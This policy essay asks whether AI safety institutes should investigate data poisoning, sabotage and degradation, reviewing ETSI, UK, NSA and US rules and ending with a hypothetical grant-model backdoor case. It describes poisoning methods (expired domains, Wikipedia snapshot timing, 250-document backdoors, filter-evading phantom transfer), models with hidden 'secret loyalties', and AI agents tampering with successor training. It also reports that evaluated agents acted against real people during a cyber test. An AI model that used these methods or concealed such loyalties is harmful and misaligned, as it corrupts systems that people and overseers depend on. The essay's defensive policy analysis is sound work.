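ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned public data after training, "if at all", so it asks them to keep records they can check later. Suppose a newspaper reveals that someone took over a popular recipe site from March to May and filled it with dangerous advice on food allergies. A developer that recorded the address and date of each page it collected can check whether it took any from the site during those months. If it recorded only the address, it can't tell whether it collected the poisoned version or the clean one. The standard recommends recording the date but doesn't require it.

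Records of this kind do not help reveal unreported attacks. The developer also keeps the records itself. It should make its documentation available to businesses that use its model, but it has no duty to send it to a public authority.

### Does the code bind anyone?

The code is voluntary, so its "requirements" apply only to organisations that want to claim they follow it. There is no fine for ignoring it. National standards bodies had to adopt ETSI's standard by 30 September 2026 and withdraw any conflicting standards, but this did not oblige companies to comply.

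A standard can gain legal weight if lawmakers link it to a law. The Estonian standards body, EVS, lists no related directives or regulations in its entry for *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The EU's binding rule on poisoning is in the AI Act and applies to high-risk systems, whether or not a company adopts the standard.

Customers could still push developers to follow the standard. An organisation that follows it must investigate any outside provider it works with, and should ensure that the provider follows the standard too. A bank could therefore refuse to buy a model from a developer that keeps no record of its training data, or require such records in a contract, which a court could enforce.

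For that, the bank would need a way to check the developer's claims. In June 2026, Narayan said the government was still working with ETSI on a method to assess whether an organisation meets the standard. His department had published a guide to putting the standard into practice and run pilot workshops for small businesses and some professions. To decide whether organisations needed more guidance, it was using a survey of how they secure AI.

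The UK government wrote that the code is unlikely to cover companies that sell models but neither develop nor deploy them, and that these companies should look to the government's general codes on software and cyber governance. It also warned that some provisions suit open-source models less well. A company that resells a poisoned free model might therefore have no specific duties under the AI code, although its customers would.

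### The cyber agency and the research laboratory

The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and advises the country on cybersecurity. Its November 2023 guidelines on secure AI development, which 19 international partners endorsed, laid the groundwork for the code. The centre helps protect models mainly by advising developers on how to build systems that are hard to attack, while the institute studies what the most advanced systems do when someone attacks them.

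The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) has the clearest official purpose on the subject. *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* gives LASR's aim as better detection, disruption and deterrence of "threats to and from AI". Like the UK institute's agenda, that includes both attacks on models and misuse.

The government announced the laboratory at a NATO cyber conference in November 2024, with £8.2 million from its Integrated Security Fund, according to LASR (2024). The laboratory is a partnership of government, universities and industry. The University of Oxford researches AI security and risks in the supply chain, where a poisoned dataset or a tampered model would enter a product. Queen's University Belfast works with companies on security technology, the Alan Turing Institute does research for national security, and the innovation company Plexal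 brings in businesses. The partners also want to turn research into products that British companies can sell.

Plexal lists the institute as a partner in LASR, alongside GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's laboratory. When the government announced LASR, a Telecoms.com reporter wrote in *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* that the institute "seems to cover a lot of the same ground".

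LASR's work overlaps with the UK institute's, but this has not obviously caused waste. The Alan Turing Institute, one of LASR's founding partners, helped the UK institute run the 250-document experiment, so at least some of the people involved are working together. A more practical concern is that each body might leave the search for tampering in commercial frontier models to the other, since LASR does not list testing those models among its activities.

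The institute is also much larger than LASR. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reported that the government gave the institute an extra £120 million in October 2026, which is almost 15 times LASR's initial funding. The package, worth about £600 million, also included £130 million for new projects to improve the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and an unspecified sum for the National Cyber Security Centre to expand in Manchester. Reuters described the package as largely a defence against threats from AI. Better-defended computers would make it harder to steal or alter a model's parameters, but would do little about poisoned web pages.

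### American guidance on training data

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) contains the most detailed official advice on poisoning. The agency's AI Security Center published it in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is mainly for organisations that use AI, especially government agencies, defense companies and operators of critical infrastructure. In its announcement, the NSA (2025) "encouraged" them to adopt the practices.

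The agencies separate three ways of collecting data from the web, because each needs a different defence:

- **A fixed list of links.** An attacker can often buy enough expired addresses for about $1,000. The person who compiles the list can publish a checksum for each item, and developers can discard anything that no longer matches.
- **Snapshots of a site that anyone can edit.** Wikipedia publishes copies of its content twice a month at known times. An attacker can make false edits just before the copy, so that editors have no time to remove them. One analysis found that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The site could copy pages in random order, or hold back recent edits until someone has reviewed them.
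- **A general crawl of the web.** Checksums don't work here, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with. The agencies suggest relying on material only when many separate websites agree on it.

The third is closest to how developers collect much of the text for large language models, and it has the weakest defence. Checking whether websites agree gives some protection against a lone attacker, but a group like the Pravda network can make its own sites, about 150 of them, agree with each other. The agencies advise organisations that cannot examine such data properly to avoid it until there are better ways to establish trust. They also concede that filtering out malicious data at this scale is "a best-effort endeavor" and that they cannot yet prescribe exact methods for it.

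Most buyers never see a model's training data, so the agencies tell them to ask the developer to certify that the data contained no *known* compromised material. A developer could honestly sign that certificate for a poisoned model if nobody had discovered the poisoning. The certificate would still have some value, because a developer that had ignored a warning could not honestly sign it.

Two other pieces of advice look weaker given later evidence. The agencies recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that doubling the clean text made little difference to their backdoor. The agencies also tell operators to suspect ordinary drift when a model changes slowly and an attack when it changes abruptly. That is a reasonable first guess for crude sabotage, but it fails for a backdoor that was there from the start,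 since there is no change to notice. Anthropic's accidental faults in 2025 also show that a model can change abruptly without an attack.

### What became of the Secure AI Act?

In May 2024, US senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, proposed a bill to give this work a firmer legal basis. The US Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) named data poisoning as a technique that exploits a security vulnerability in AI. The bill would have established an AI Security Center at the NSA by law, although the agency had already created one in September 2023. It would also have given some of the work on attacks to NIST and CISA.

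The center would have run a subsidised test-bed where outside researchers could study AI security, including that of companies' private models if the companies agreed. It would also have had to coordinate with the US AI Safety Institute, as the US center was then called. NIST and CISA would have adapted the national catalogues of software flaws to include weaknesses in AI, and built a public database of AI security and safety incidents. Another provision dealt with the supply chain, including poorly documented training data and the use of remote workers to label data or rate a model's answers.

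The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it and never became law. The database entry for US Congress' *Secure A.I. Act* (2024) marks it as defunct. But its section on the NSA had a second life. The Senate's draft of the yearly intelligence bill, US Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), kept the test-bed, the access to private models and the coordination with NIST. The version that passed in December 2024, US Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, did not:

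| Task of the NSA's center | Secure AI Act | Law of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidance against attacks on AI | Yes | Yes |
| Promote secure use of AI in national security systems and defense companies | Yes | Yes |
| Run a test-bed for outside researchers | Yes | No |
| Arrange researchers' access to private models | Yes | No |
| Coordinate with the US center at NIST | Yes | No |

Congress thus gave the NSA the job of advising on attacks but removed the parts that would have helped people look for them. The loss is smaller than the table suggests, because the law also lets the NSA's director give the center other functions. In 2026, Trump used his own authority to give the agency a large role in testing models. *Here are the key tech workforce provisions in the 2025 intel authorization* (Federal News Network, 2024) notes that the director cannot close the center until three years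 after the law passed. The NSA center's advisory role is therefore more secure than the remit of the US center, which rests on executive instructions.

In December 2025, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) gave the NSA the additional task of writing guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The agency must identify vulnerabilities to "theft or sabotage" and consider where in development an adversary could damage the model's integrity or availability, which would include the collection of training data. The NSA may publish the guidance in classified form, in which case civilian developers might never see it.

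### Binding rules for the Pentagon's suppliers

The same defense act is the best evidence that American protection goes beyond advice. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the defense secretary 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to set a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must address tampering, prompt injection, model extraction and attacks through suppliers. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems to protect them against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation".

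US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the defense secretary to write a security framework that covers data poisoning and tampering, then change the procurement rules so that contractors have to follow it. The framework applies to any AI system the department acquires, along with its parameters and the data used to develop it. The most capable systems face the strictest requirements.

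This could protect civilians as well. A developer that sells a model to the armed forces may well use the same training data for its public products, and it would be odd to clean the data for only one customer. But Congress set no deadline for the framework or the new procurement rules, and it told the secretary to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development. A developer with no defense contract would not have to comply, nor would one that sold the Pentagon only cloud storage for other data.

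### What is still uncovered?

#### Advice without tests

Most of the documents tell organisations how to protect a model and leave them to judge their own success. Governments also do some testing themselves. The UK institute has attacked agents on a large scale, and the US center has looked for security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Those projects tested how well models withstand the testers' own attacks, not whether somebody else had already attacked them. Even the institute's poisoning study did not check for earlier attacks, since the researchers planted the backdoors in their own models.

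#### Nobody inspects frontier training data

The British code, the ETSI standard and the American guidance all rely on developers to examine and document their own data. The main exceptions are the Pentagon's planned rules and the EU's AI Office, which can demand documents from the developers of the largest models. Either could lead to an inspection, but neither requires an inspection for poisoning.

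Inspecting training data would be difficult even with access to it. For the largest model in the 250-document experiment, an inspector would have had to find 250 poisoned documents among about 155 million, assuming all the documents were as long as the poisoned ones. Frontier models are trained on far more text. A full set of records is more useful for following up a tip than for finding poison without one, and ETSI expects developers to use the records that way.

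#### Backdoors that ordinary security misses

Several recommended measures, such as checksums and restoring an earlier version, come from conventional cybersecurity and assume that a clean version once existed. They do not help if the poisoned data entered during the first round of training, because every version of the model then contains the backdoor.

Other measures help even when nobody knows about the backdoor. Under the ETSI standard, developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. If an assistant can read a company's calendar but not its payroll, a stranger who triggers a hidden instruction can get at most the calendar. Operators who study their logs may also notice the odd behaviour after it has happened a few times. The standard therefore does more to limit the damage from a backdoor than to help find one before release.

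#### Where to report a poisoned model

Suppose a student discovers that a free model, downloaded two million times, gives dangerous instructions whenever a certain phrase appears. The British code requires developers to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, so she could report it to the developer. That works if the developer is a company with a reputation to protect, but it is useless if an anonymous account uploaded the model or the developer planted the backdoor.

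She could also try a cybersecurity agency. The National Cyber Security Centre and CISA both take reports of cyber incidents, and the EU requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents. These channels weaken the claim that she would have nowhere to go. But she has found no break-in and may not know who, if anyone, is responsible. She also can't tell from the guidance which agency would examine the model or warn the people who have downloaded it.

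The database proposed in the Secure AI Act would have suited her case better than most existing channels. NIST would have accepted reports of "confirmed or suspected" incidents from researchers, companies and civil society groups, so she could have filed one without first proving that anyone had attacked the model. NIST would also have kept the people affected anonymous and given priority to AI systems that many people use. The section that Congress enacted in 2024 did not include the database.

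## Should the mandates extend to data poisoning and model degradation?

The case for explicitly assigning AI safety institutes to work on data poisoning is strong. It is weaker for sabotage and weakest for accidental degradation. The most detailed plan for protecting models from tampering calls for much more government work, but it assigns most of that work to other agencies. Anyone who wants to widen an institute's mandate therefore has to show both that governments should do more and that an institute is the right body to do it.

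Extending the mandates would change more in some countries than in others. The UK institute already lists poisoning among its research plans, so ministers would be making this planned research mandatory. The US center would take on a new subject, because it is instructed to look for backdoors only in adversaries' systems.

### The plan to protect AI integrity

Banerjee and Aarne wrote the plan for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. They argue that companies work to keep their models available because they lose money and customers during outages, and that the secrecy of model parameters gets at least some attention. They think integrity gets too little attention from both companies and governments. A company's reputation would suffer if its model was found to contain a backdoor, but Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will lead companies to fund the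 necessary research and engineering.

They also point to the US government's growing dependence on AI, reporting that 64% of federal employees use it at least several times a week and that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. These figures are better evidence of heavy use than of dependence, since an employee who tidies up emails with a chatbot could manage without it. Doing without AI would be much harder for an agency whose software comes largely from AI coding tools.

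#### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne's main long-term worry about subversion, in which a model serves the attacker, is *secret loyalties*. A purchasing assistant with a backdoor might favour one supplier whenever an invoice contained a certain code. An assistant with a secret loyalty would look for ways to favour that supplier without needing a trigger, and would hide what it was doing. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models cannot yet scheme on someone's behalf in this way, but may soon be able to.

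They are more cautious about sabotage, which they consider unlikely at AI's current level because AI is not yet essential to developing weapons. They still recommend preparing early, since hostile states have sabotaged nuclear and industrial technology before. They expect performance tests to reveal general sabotage, but the tests may miss narrow sabotage.

They think hostile states are the most likely attackers, followed by insiders and terrorist groups. They expect little interest from ordinary criminals, who can earn more from ransomware or stolen data. They also list AI agents, because a model with its own goals could tamper with the training of its successor. That danger is less remote now that companies use AI to build their next models, as the UK institute's directors wrote in the letter quoted in Byrne's transcript.

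#### Lines of defence

Banerjee and Aarne consider all four of their lines of defence underdeveloped: infrastructure security, data auditing, model auditing and AI control. For example, a checksum can confirm that a company is running the right model, but during training the parameters change constantly, so there is no fixed version to check them against. Auditors who can only question a finished model are unlikely to find a backdoor, so they need access to its parameters.

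Data filters have a different weakness, which is that an attacker can get past them by planting more documents. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to create a backdoor, and a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would be only about 0.0003% of the training data of a model with five trillion parameters, so they conclude that even an excellent filter is not enough.

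The same calculation also supports a more hopeful conclusion, because the filter forces the attacker to plant a thousand times as much text. The calculation also assumes that 250 documents would work on a model almost 400 times larger than any in the experiment that produced that number. An attack called *phantom transfer* is more worrying. Researchers gave a filtering model an exact description of the attack, and the model still failed to remove the poisoned examples.

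#### Four recommendations

| Recommendation | Who would do it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercises | Intelligence agencies and private security firms | The agencies try to break into developers' systems, and the firms try to poison or sabotage models |
| Voluntary security standards | NIST, with the US center | Three levels of protection against increasingly powerful attackers |
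| An information-sharing centre | The Department of Homeland Security | Developers, data centre operators and security agencies warn each other of attacks |
| Research programmes | Agencies that fund high-risk research, such as DARPA and IARPA | One programme each on detecting subversion, securing infrastructure and AI control |

The exercises have a precedent from 1997, when an NSA team simulated attacks on US military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools. The weaknesses it found helped lead to the creation of what became US Cyber Command. The new exercises would start with one or two volunteer companies. The security firms would attack copies of the companies' systems to avoid ruining a real training run. By the third year, the government could require developers with large federal contracts to take part.

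The lowest level of the standards would protect against groups of about ten experienced people with up to $1 million. The highest would protect against a state that commits 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion over several years.

The information-sharing centre would include companies that develop AI, unlike the one in the White House's AI Action Plan, which covers industries that use it. Banerjee and Aarne also want legal protection for developers that tell each other about poisoning attacks, because competition law may not clearly allow it.

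The US center's only task in the four recommendations is to help NIST with the standards. The plan is therefore good support for the view that governments should protect models' integrity, but it does not settle whether an institute should be in charge.

### Why choose an institute?

The argument based on staff and early access is an inference from the institutes' record, not one that Banerjee and Aarne make. The UK institute has more than a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan, and has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* from CEPA, a think tank on European policy. Its researchers also helped run the 250-document experiment.

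That experiment is relevant because Banerjee and Aarne say they are unsure how to stage an exercise that poisons the first round of training. Attacking a real training run could ruin it at enormous cost, and later training might remove the poison anyway. The institute and its partners trained their own small models, which avoided the risk of ruining an expensive one.

An institute also has its own reason to look for tampering, since its finding that a model poses little risk of misuse holds only if nobody has tampered with the model.

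Early access to models is a weaker reason to extend the mandates than staff, because the institutes mostly test finished models by prompting them. To look for backdoors, they would also need the parameters, which companies might refuse to share. Early access would be most useful if an institute already suspected a problem, because the developer could then investigate before the model's public release.

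Banerjee and Aarne's argument about underinvestment supports new rules or purchasing conditions at least as well as it supports a wider mandate. An institute without powers cannot make a company spend more on checking its data, but a large customer can, and so can a law like the one that will bind the Pentagon's suppliers. The customer would still need to know what to demand and whether the developer's evidence was any good, and an institute could help a ministry with no machine-learning staff work this out.

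The government could also reduce its dependence on any one model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers, so that employees can use one to check another's output. This would catch a fault that only one model has, but would fail if all the developers had trained on the same poisoned pages.

### What would a wider mandate cost?

Staff time is the most serious constraint. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned against overstretching the UK institute's technical staff. They think the institute should work where it adds unique value, and should not become a research funder or lead the introduction of AI in public services. They call for a "conscious political decision" about its support for private AI testing firms, not about poisoning.

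It is reasonable to apply the same test to poisoning, so ministers who add it as a duty should do so openly and decide what the institute will stop doing. Adding poisoning would be a smaller step because the institute already plans to study it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also accept that moving some effort away from pre-release tests would free up staff.

Another of their proposals could cover data poisoning and model degradation. They want the institute to consider a research programme on AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system. Those would include claims about where the training data came from.

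A recent incident shows how little spare capacity the institute has. In August 2026, it reported that AI agents it was evaluating had taken action against real people during a cybersecurity test. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and put several teams to work on better security, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was able to resume most evaluations only around 1 October. If it had also been required to examine suspected poisoning, it might have had to choose between that and the security work.

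One objection is that extending the mandate would duplicate the cyber agencies' existing duties. If the institute set up its own service for handling attacks, companies might have to report the same incident twice. But the National Cyber Security Centre mostly gives advice on protecting models, so there would be little overlap if the institute were mandated to examine the model itself while the centre investigated any break-in.

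**Loss of focus** is a danger mainly if the mandate uses a word as broad as "degradation". An institute responsible for every outdated answer and faulty software update could end up handling complaints from AI companies' customers. Ministers could avoid most of the problem by limiting this part of the mandate to research on detecting tampering and to suspected cases in models that public services use.

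**Voluntary agreements may not give institutes access to training data.** This is a good reason not to expect much from a new mandate alone. A company can let an institute test its model but refuse to disclose the training data, because the data is a trade secret or exposes the company to copyright claims. The institute could still do useful work by examining models that anyone can download, testing detection methods on models it has poisoned itself, and asking companies to run searches and report the results. But it could rarely establish how a private model had acquired a backdoor.

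### Could a security mandate make AI less safe?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, raise a more basic objection. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that prioritising security threats over safety hazards will make national security failures worse, because the two are closely connected.

Khlaaf and Myers West use "safety" as nuclear power engineers do. A system is safe if the risk of harm in a particular use stays below a level that society has agreed to accept. One scale they cite has four levels. A system at the lowest level may fail up to 10% of the times it has to work, and one at the highest may fail no more than 0.01% of the time. Measuring a model's general abilities or probing it for harmful answers does not produce a comparable failure rate. They name the UK institute among the bodies that take this approach,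 and warn that such testing can lead officials to approve systems that only look safe.

Khlaaf and Myers West warn that outsiders could change a model's data or parameters, particularly when the armed forces use commercial models. Their argument is a reason not to call a model safe just because a search for tampering found nothing, rather than a reason to ignore poisoning. A hospital's diagnostic model might be free of tampering and still miss one tumour in five because its developer trained it badly.

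The UK institute changed its name in February 2025. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf welcomed signs that it might investigate the risks of military AI, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that cleared systems before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

That independence is hard to achieve for an institute that relies on companies' consent. The more it needs a company's data, the more the company can influence what it examines. The institute would probably need legal powers to become properly independent. An imperfect inspection may still be better than none, provided the institute states what it did not see. It could also report how often a model fails at a specific job, so that a ministry could compare that rate with the rate it is willing to accept.

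### Four ways to assign the work

- **Research discretion.** This is the UK institute's present position. Its researchers may study poisoning, and may drop it when something more urgent comes up.
- **An explicit written task.** A minister instructs the institute to research tampering and examine suspected cases. In Britain a letter would be enough. In the US, the commerce secretary could extend the instruction on backdoors to American models.
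- **A joint duty with the cyber agency.** The two bodies share the task under a written agreement that names who leads.
- **A statutory duty with access powers.** A law makes the institute responsible and lets it demand models and records from developers.

Britain already has a partial model for the joint duty. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to AI-agent incidents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the digital department is also involved. The announcement concerned agents, not poisoned models, but a hijacked agent could belong to either category.

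The statutory design has the most named supporters, though they are mainly concerned about other dangers. The campaign group ControlAI wants to make the UK institute an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, objects that the institute can neither compel companies to work with it nor act on a serious risk it finds. In the House of Lords in June 2026, a peer complained that Anthropic had released a model even though the institute had found ways around the model's safeguards, and asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches.

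The government's position has shifted. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says the government once promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, although the stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. In July 2025 an MP asked whether Peter Kyle, then science secretary, planned to give the institute statutory powers. His junior minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, and made no commitment. By October 2026 Narayan was prepared to legislate "wherever necessary".

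A law would not be enough without people to enforce it. In the same speech, Narayan recalled that early laws to protect children in British factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The inspectorate Parliament created in 1833 began with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. An institute with the right to see every developer's training data but only three people to read it would be in much the same position.

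### A suspicious phrase in a ministry

In a hypothetical case, a British ministry uses an AI model to assess applications for flood repair grants. A clerk notices that the model recommends approval whenever an application mentions a "blue heron survey", which doesn't exist. She tries the phrase on made-up applications and gets the same result. The ministry bought the service from a British firm, which had fine-tuned an American developer's private model. Nobody knows whether an attacker planted the phrase or the model picked up an accidental pattern.

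Under every design, the ministry can stop using the model immediately. It can also inspect whatever its contract allows, so a ministry that insisted on seeing data records when it bought the service would be in a better position. The designs differ in what happens next:

| Design | Who hears about it | Who can inspect the training data | Who decides what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research discretion | Whoever the ministry thinks of telling | The firm and the developer, for their own data | The ministry for its own use, the two companies for other customers |
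| Explicit written task | The institute, as the named contact | The same, unless the companies let the institute in | The same, with the institute's advice |
| Joint duty | The institute and the cyber agency, through one contact | The same, unless the companies let either body in | The same, with joint advice |
| Statutory duty | The institute, because the law requires a report | The institute, as far as British law reaches | The ministry for its own use, and a minister or regulator for other customers |

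#### If the institute acts at its discretion

The ministry would probably call the firm first, and perhaps the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute might hear about the problem only by chance. In March 2026 an MP asked how the institute receives systematic information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure. Narayan's answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, described information the institute gets from developers and insights it passes to government departments. He did not name a channel for departments to report problems to the institute.

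If the institute did hear about the problem, it could help or decline. The firm might remove the phrase with a quick fix and never find out where it came from.

#### If it has a written task

The ministry would know whom to call, and the institute would have staff to work on the case. Those staff could make progress without seeing any training data. For example, they could give the same applications to the American developer's original model. If the phrase had no effect on that model, the British firm's fine-tuning would be the more likely source. They could also try variations of the phrase and look for others that had the same effect.

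The institute would still need the companies' permission to go further. It could advise the ministry not to resume the service until the companies answered. That would put some pressure on them, but less on a large developer for which the contract is small.

#### If it shares the duty with the cyber agency

The National Cyber Security Centre could look for signs that someone had broken into the firm's computers, while the institute examined the model. Each would need the other's findings. A break-in two days before fine-tuning would make sabotage or a planted backdoor much more plausible, while a phrase that also appeared in the American original would suggest that the break-in was a coincidence.

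The main risk is that each body waits for the other to act. The agreement should therefore name one of them to receive the first report and set a deadline for deciding which one leads. The agreement might still not give either body access to the training data.

#### If it has statutory powers

The law could require the ministry to report the problem, but only if it counted as an incident. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the success of compulsory reporting will depend on such definitions and on which organisations it covers. If the definition required actual harm, a ministry that noticed the phrase before paying any false claims would not have to report it. The Cabinet Office has promised to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses.

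The institute could also demand records from the British firm and search its data for the phrase. Banerjee and Aarne think tracing a known bad behaviour to its source is more feasible than looking for every kind of poison. Finding several hundred fake applications that praised a blue heron survey would be strong evidence of poisoning. Finding nothing would prove less, because researchers have built backdoors whose trigger and harmful behaviour never appear in the training data.

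Getting data from the American developer would be harder. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most leading developers are in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction. Penalties could also drive a developer out of the British market.

The law would also have to name who could order companies to warn other customers or withdraw the model. ControlAI would give these powers to the institute, but the committee wants the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, informed by expert bodies. Khlaaf and Myers West reach a similar view from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who held that in a democracy technical experts should measure risks and leave the decision to others. Separating the roles also has a practical advantage, because companies may speak more openly to investigators who cannot punish them.

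### Which problems belong in the mandate?

**Data poisoning** justifies giving the institutes an explicit written task and an agreed procedure for working with the cyber agency. The experiments make the threat credible, the institutes have relevant skills, and a minister could assign the task without new legislation. The ministry case shows that staff can learn a good deal before anyone opens the training data. Compulsory access to that data would help most when someone already suspects poisoning. Investigating poisoning is a weaker reason for a new law than testing models before release, but if Parliament creates access powers for testing, those powers should cover data records.

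Model poisoning belongs in the same task. Investigators often cannot tell at first whether an attacker changed the data or the parameters.

**Sabotage** does not yet justify a separate programme. Developers and users can usually notice a general loss of ability, and even Banerjee and Aarne consider such attacks unlikely for now. Narrow sabotage suits an institute better, because ordinary test scores can miss it. For example, the grant model might work well but reject nearly every application from one town. The institute could investigate this with much the same staff and methods it uses for backdoors, so the task on poisoning could cover narrow sabotage at little extra cost. Ministers should reconsider if AI becomes central to weapons or essential services, because hostile states would then gain more from sabotage.

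Dealing with accidental degradation should mainly remain the job of the companies that run the models, the organisations that use them and sector regulators. They know what good performance looks like in a hospital or a tax office, and they can monitor a model every day, which an institute that tests it once before release cannot do.

Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is strongest here, because a family wrongly refused a flood grant suffers the same loss whether the cause was an attack or a software fault. That is a reason for someone to monitor the model's reliability, but not necessarily the institute. The institute can contribute by developing tests for others to run.

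The mandate should make one exception and let the institute examine a serious unexplained failure in a public service before anyone has shown that an attacker caused it, because intent is so hard to establish. If the blue heron phrase turned out to come from a careless example in the firm's training material, the institute could hand the case back to the ministry and the firm.
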